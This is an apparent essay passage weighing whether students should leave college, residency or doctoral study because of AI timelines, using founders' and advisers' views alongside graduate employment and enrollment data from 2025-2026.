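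In Doximity's *Why I Didn't Apply to Residency … and What I’m Doing Instead*, Aditya Jain explains that after five years at Harvard Medical School he decided not to practise medicine and is founding a company to predict illness. He first argues that AI could make his expertise obsolete. It already takes patients' histories, suggests diagnoses and drafts notes, and he wonders what his expertise would be worth when he finished residency in 2030, let alone when he retired in 2080. He doesn't expect doctors to disappear in his lifetime, but he fears that the job will shrink to approving a machine's recommendations, like "a customer service representative with liability".

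Jain's main evidence is a radiology test on which qualified specialists score 83% and residents 45%. One Google model scored 30%, and by January 2026 a newer one scored 51%. Jain calls this a gain of 27 points in a year, but the difference is 21. At either rate, AI would overtake the specialists on the test by about 2027, so the error hardly affects his point. The weakness is in inferring performance on the job from performance on the test, which is where Hinton went wrong in 2016.

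On money alone, Jain would need to be very confident that a doctor's extra pay will end soon. Suppose a four-year residency costs a new doctor $80,000 a year in lost pay and then adds $200,000 a year. Residency is worth finishing unless the yearly chance that the extra pay ends is above about 27%. But Jain also argues that the choice is urgent, because the next few years will settle how medicine uses AI and because doctors who finish training at 35, with debts and perhaps a family, rarely take big risks. He kept his medical degree and says it gave him the foundation for the new work, so his case supports stopping at a natural break more than never starting.

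### Missing the boom

Many students who leave college during the AI boom want to start companies, and their reasoning has the same form as the urgency argument, with a business opportunity in place of the catastrophe. Patrick Collison, who left MIT twice and co-founded the payments company Stripe, told young founders in July 2026 that he had also once thought the opportunities in Silicon Valley might be gone in three or four years. "In hindsight, I think that was a poor intuition," he said, because there had been plenty of opportunities for decades (Fore 2026, *Despite dropping out of MIT to build $159 billion fintech Stripe*).

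Collison's experience is good evidence about ordinary technology booms, but a student who believes that AI will soon run companies better than people can will answer that this boom really is the last one. Stripe's history can't refute that. Collison also said that dropping out carries little risk, because nobody ever held it against him and a student can go back. He once went back himself, but he had just sold a company for $5 million. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos called the famous dropouts "the exception" and thought that ten more years of experience had improved his own company's chances.

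In *Think Thrice Before Dropping Out*, Taneja (2026) explains why investors may encourage students to take a risk that is bad for the students. A fund that backs many founders needs only a few great successes, so most of its bets can fail, but each student has only one career. Taneja adds that the dropouts whom investors choose are often talented enough to do well even if their companies fail, so their results are weak evidence of how other students would do.

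Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, has also told high-school students who want to found a company one day that they should probably not do it yet (Fortune, 2025). He wrote that people found a company to "make something people want, not to learn". His distinction applies to people who fear AI, though he was not answering them. People doing urgent work learn whatever the work happens to need, and a 19-year-old who goes straight into it may never learn the things that would have made them much more useful at 25.

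### What advisers now recommend

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team and has a doctorate in AI, advises against long study. "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD," he said, according to Fortune (2025), apparently meaning that the main research problems would be solved. He made the same prediction about applying AI to robots. A student who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2025 would finish in 2030.

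He was almost as discouraging about law and medicine. His reason, quoted by Futurism, was that what medical students learn is "so outdated and based on memorization". This criticism of medical schools would be just as strong or weak if AI stopped improving tomorrow, and only his remark about doctorates in AI depends on a short timeline. Doctors still earn a great deal despite outdated teaching, perhaps because hospitals pay for the licence and for what doctors learn in residency.

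In *Value to a Degree*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, the economist David Deming tells students to "think in decades". He argues that people who judge a degree after a few years miss most of the return. He and Tarifi could agree on how the investment works, but they disagree about whether students will have decades in which to earn that return, and data on past graduates can't settle that.

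80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in an average career, moved its focus to AI in 2025 and called the decision a "bet" that might not pay off. Todd now describes three timelines, the shortest with AGI by 2029 and the longest with a plateau lasting decades. He does not think everyone should plan for the shortest. A senior official can have a large effect on AI policy this year, while a new graduate has little influence yet and may do more good by building skills to use later.

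This improves on the urgency argument of 2000, in which everyone had the same deadline. It also makes the second premise, that this person's contribution matters, depend on age and position. Todd thinks many people can move into work on AI risk within months, and that organisations are short of managers, communicators and policy staff as well as researchers. That weakens the case for leaving college to retrain, since someone who can switch within months can do so after graduating. But it strengthens the case for leaving to take a good job that is already on offer.

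For people worried about obsolescence, Todd recommends skills that are hard to automate or that make AI more useful, such as management, complex physical work and judgement in messy situations. He does not think a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber. Office wages start much higher, and even if they fall while plumbers' wages rise, it may be a long time before plumbers earn more. He thinks AI tips the balance towards a trade only for someone already undecided between a trade and college.

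Todd also gives a reason to think that wages may continue after AGI arrives. Cash machines halved the number of staff each bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only when people started banking on their phones. He cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold after AGI and crash some years later, once companies are fully using it. If the model is right, a graduate's best-paid years could come after AGI arrives, which is when proponents of the obsolescence argument assume that pay stops. A student who left early to avoid the crash might miss those years.

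### Faster research and slow hiring

In 1996 the idea that AI would help build better AI was speculation. By 2026 researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were telling Todd that AI tools helped them and did more and more of the work independently. Todd told Qureshi that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a 60% chance of AI research being automated by the end of 2028. Forecasters with good track records had told Todd the chance was about 10% for 2026 alone.

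This is a good reason to take short timelines more seriously than a student could have in 1996 or 2016. If Clark is right, AI will probably be doing AI research by itself before a student who started college in autumn 2026 is halfway through the third year. But these are impressions and forecasts from people who build AI or follow it closely. Automating AI research is also not the same as automating every job, since much of what a radiologist does all day, for example, is very different from writing software.

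Faster research may leave less time, which strengthens the urgency argument against long training. But if AI does a growing share of AI research, a student who leaves college to become a junior researcher may find that AI is already doing that work. That favours the kinds of work Todd lists outside research, and it favours research training only for people who expect to remain better than AI at research for long enough to use it.

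The American job market has been slow but has not collapsed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) describes employers who are hiring less and workers who are holding on to their jobs. Workers could hardly do that if AI had already made most skills worthless. This is much weaker evidence about 2031, when a student who starts next autumn would graduate, because demand for workers can stay steady until the technology that replaces them arrives, as it did for bank tellers. A skill could also lose much of its value without causing much unemployment, because some people stay in work by taking worse jobs.

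Recent graduates' unemployment rate rose from 5.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.7% in the fourth, according to the New York Fed, which also found that 42.5% of them were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree. Quartz (2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026 unemployment stayed at 5.7% and underemployment fell to 41.5%. Some of these underemployed graduates will find better jobs later, and estimates of average graduate pay already include the ones who don't, so the 41.5% is not the chance that a student's degree will be useless.

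It is also unclear how much of this AI has caused. The Economic Policy Institute blames low hiring across the whole economy, and points out that the information sector, where AI might be expected to do the most damage, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. New York Fed research reported by CBS News attributes most of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, because managers find it harder to train beginners remotely. Neither explanation rules out AI as a smaller cause. The study in which AI explained a third of the fall in the college wage premium measured pay, which can fall while employment stays steady.

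If weak hiring is the main problem, students who are already enrolled have little reason to leave. They would enter the same poor job market without a degree, and by staying they give up less in wages than they would in a boom. The case for leaving would be stronger if employers had stopped hiring graduates in particular because machines could do their work, since the degree itself would then be losing value.

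Most students have not acted on the argument for leaving. American colleges had 18.6 million students in spring 2026, 1.0% more than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring Enrollment* (2026). Fewer are taking computer science and more are taking health sciences. Computing enrollment fell in autumn 2025, by amounts ranging from 3.6% at one group of undergraduate colleges to 14.0% among graduate students, according to the Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling*. Fear of AI is a likely reason for the decline in computing, though layoffs at technology companies could have had the same effect.

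Students who respond to the obsolescence argument by changing subject give up much less than those who leave, and they need less confidence about dates. Changing subject doesn't answer the urgency argument and may even work against it, since some of the students who now avoid computing might have gone on to make AI safer. It is also a bet that health work will hold its value for longer. The last ten years in radiology support that bet, but Jain, who knows health work firsthand, has bet against it.

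Parents may be more worried than students. Prior (2026) reports in *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* that one in seven American parents has already cut back on saving for college because of fears about AI and jobs. Enrolment figures can't yet show the effect, because a child who was two in 2026 will not reach college age until 2042.
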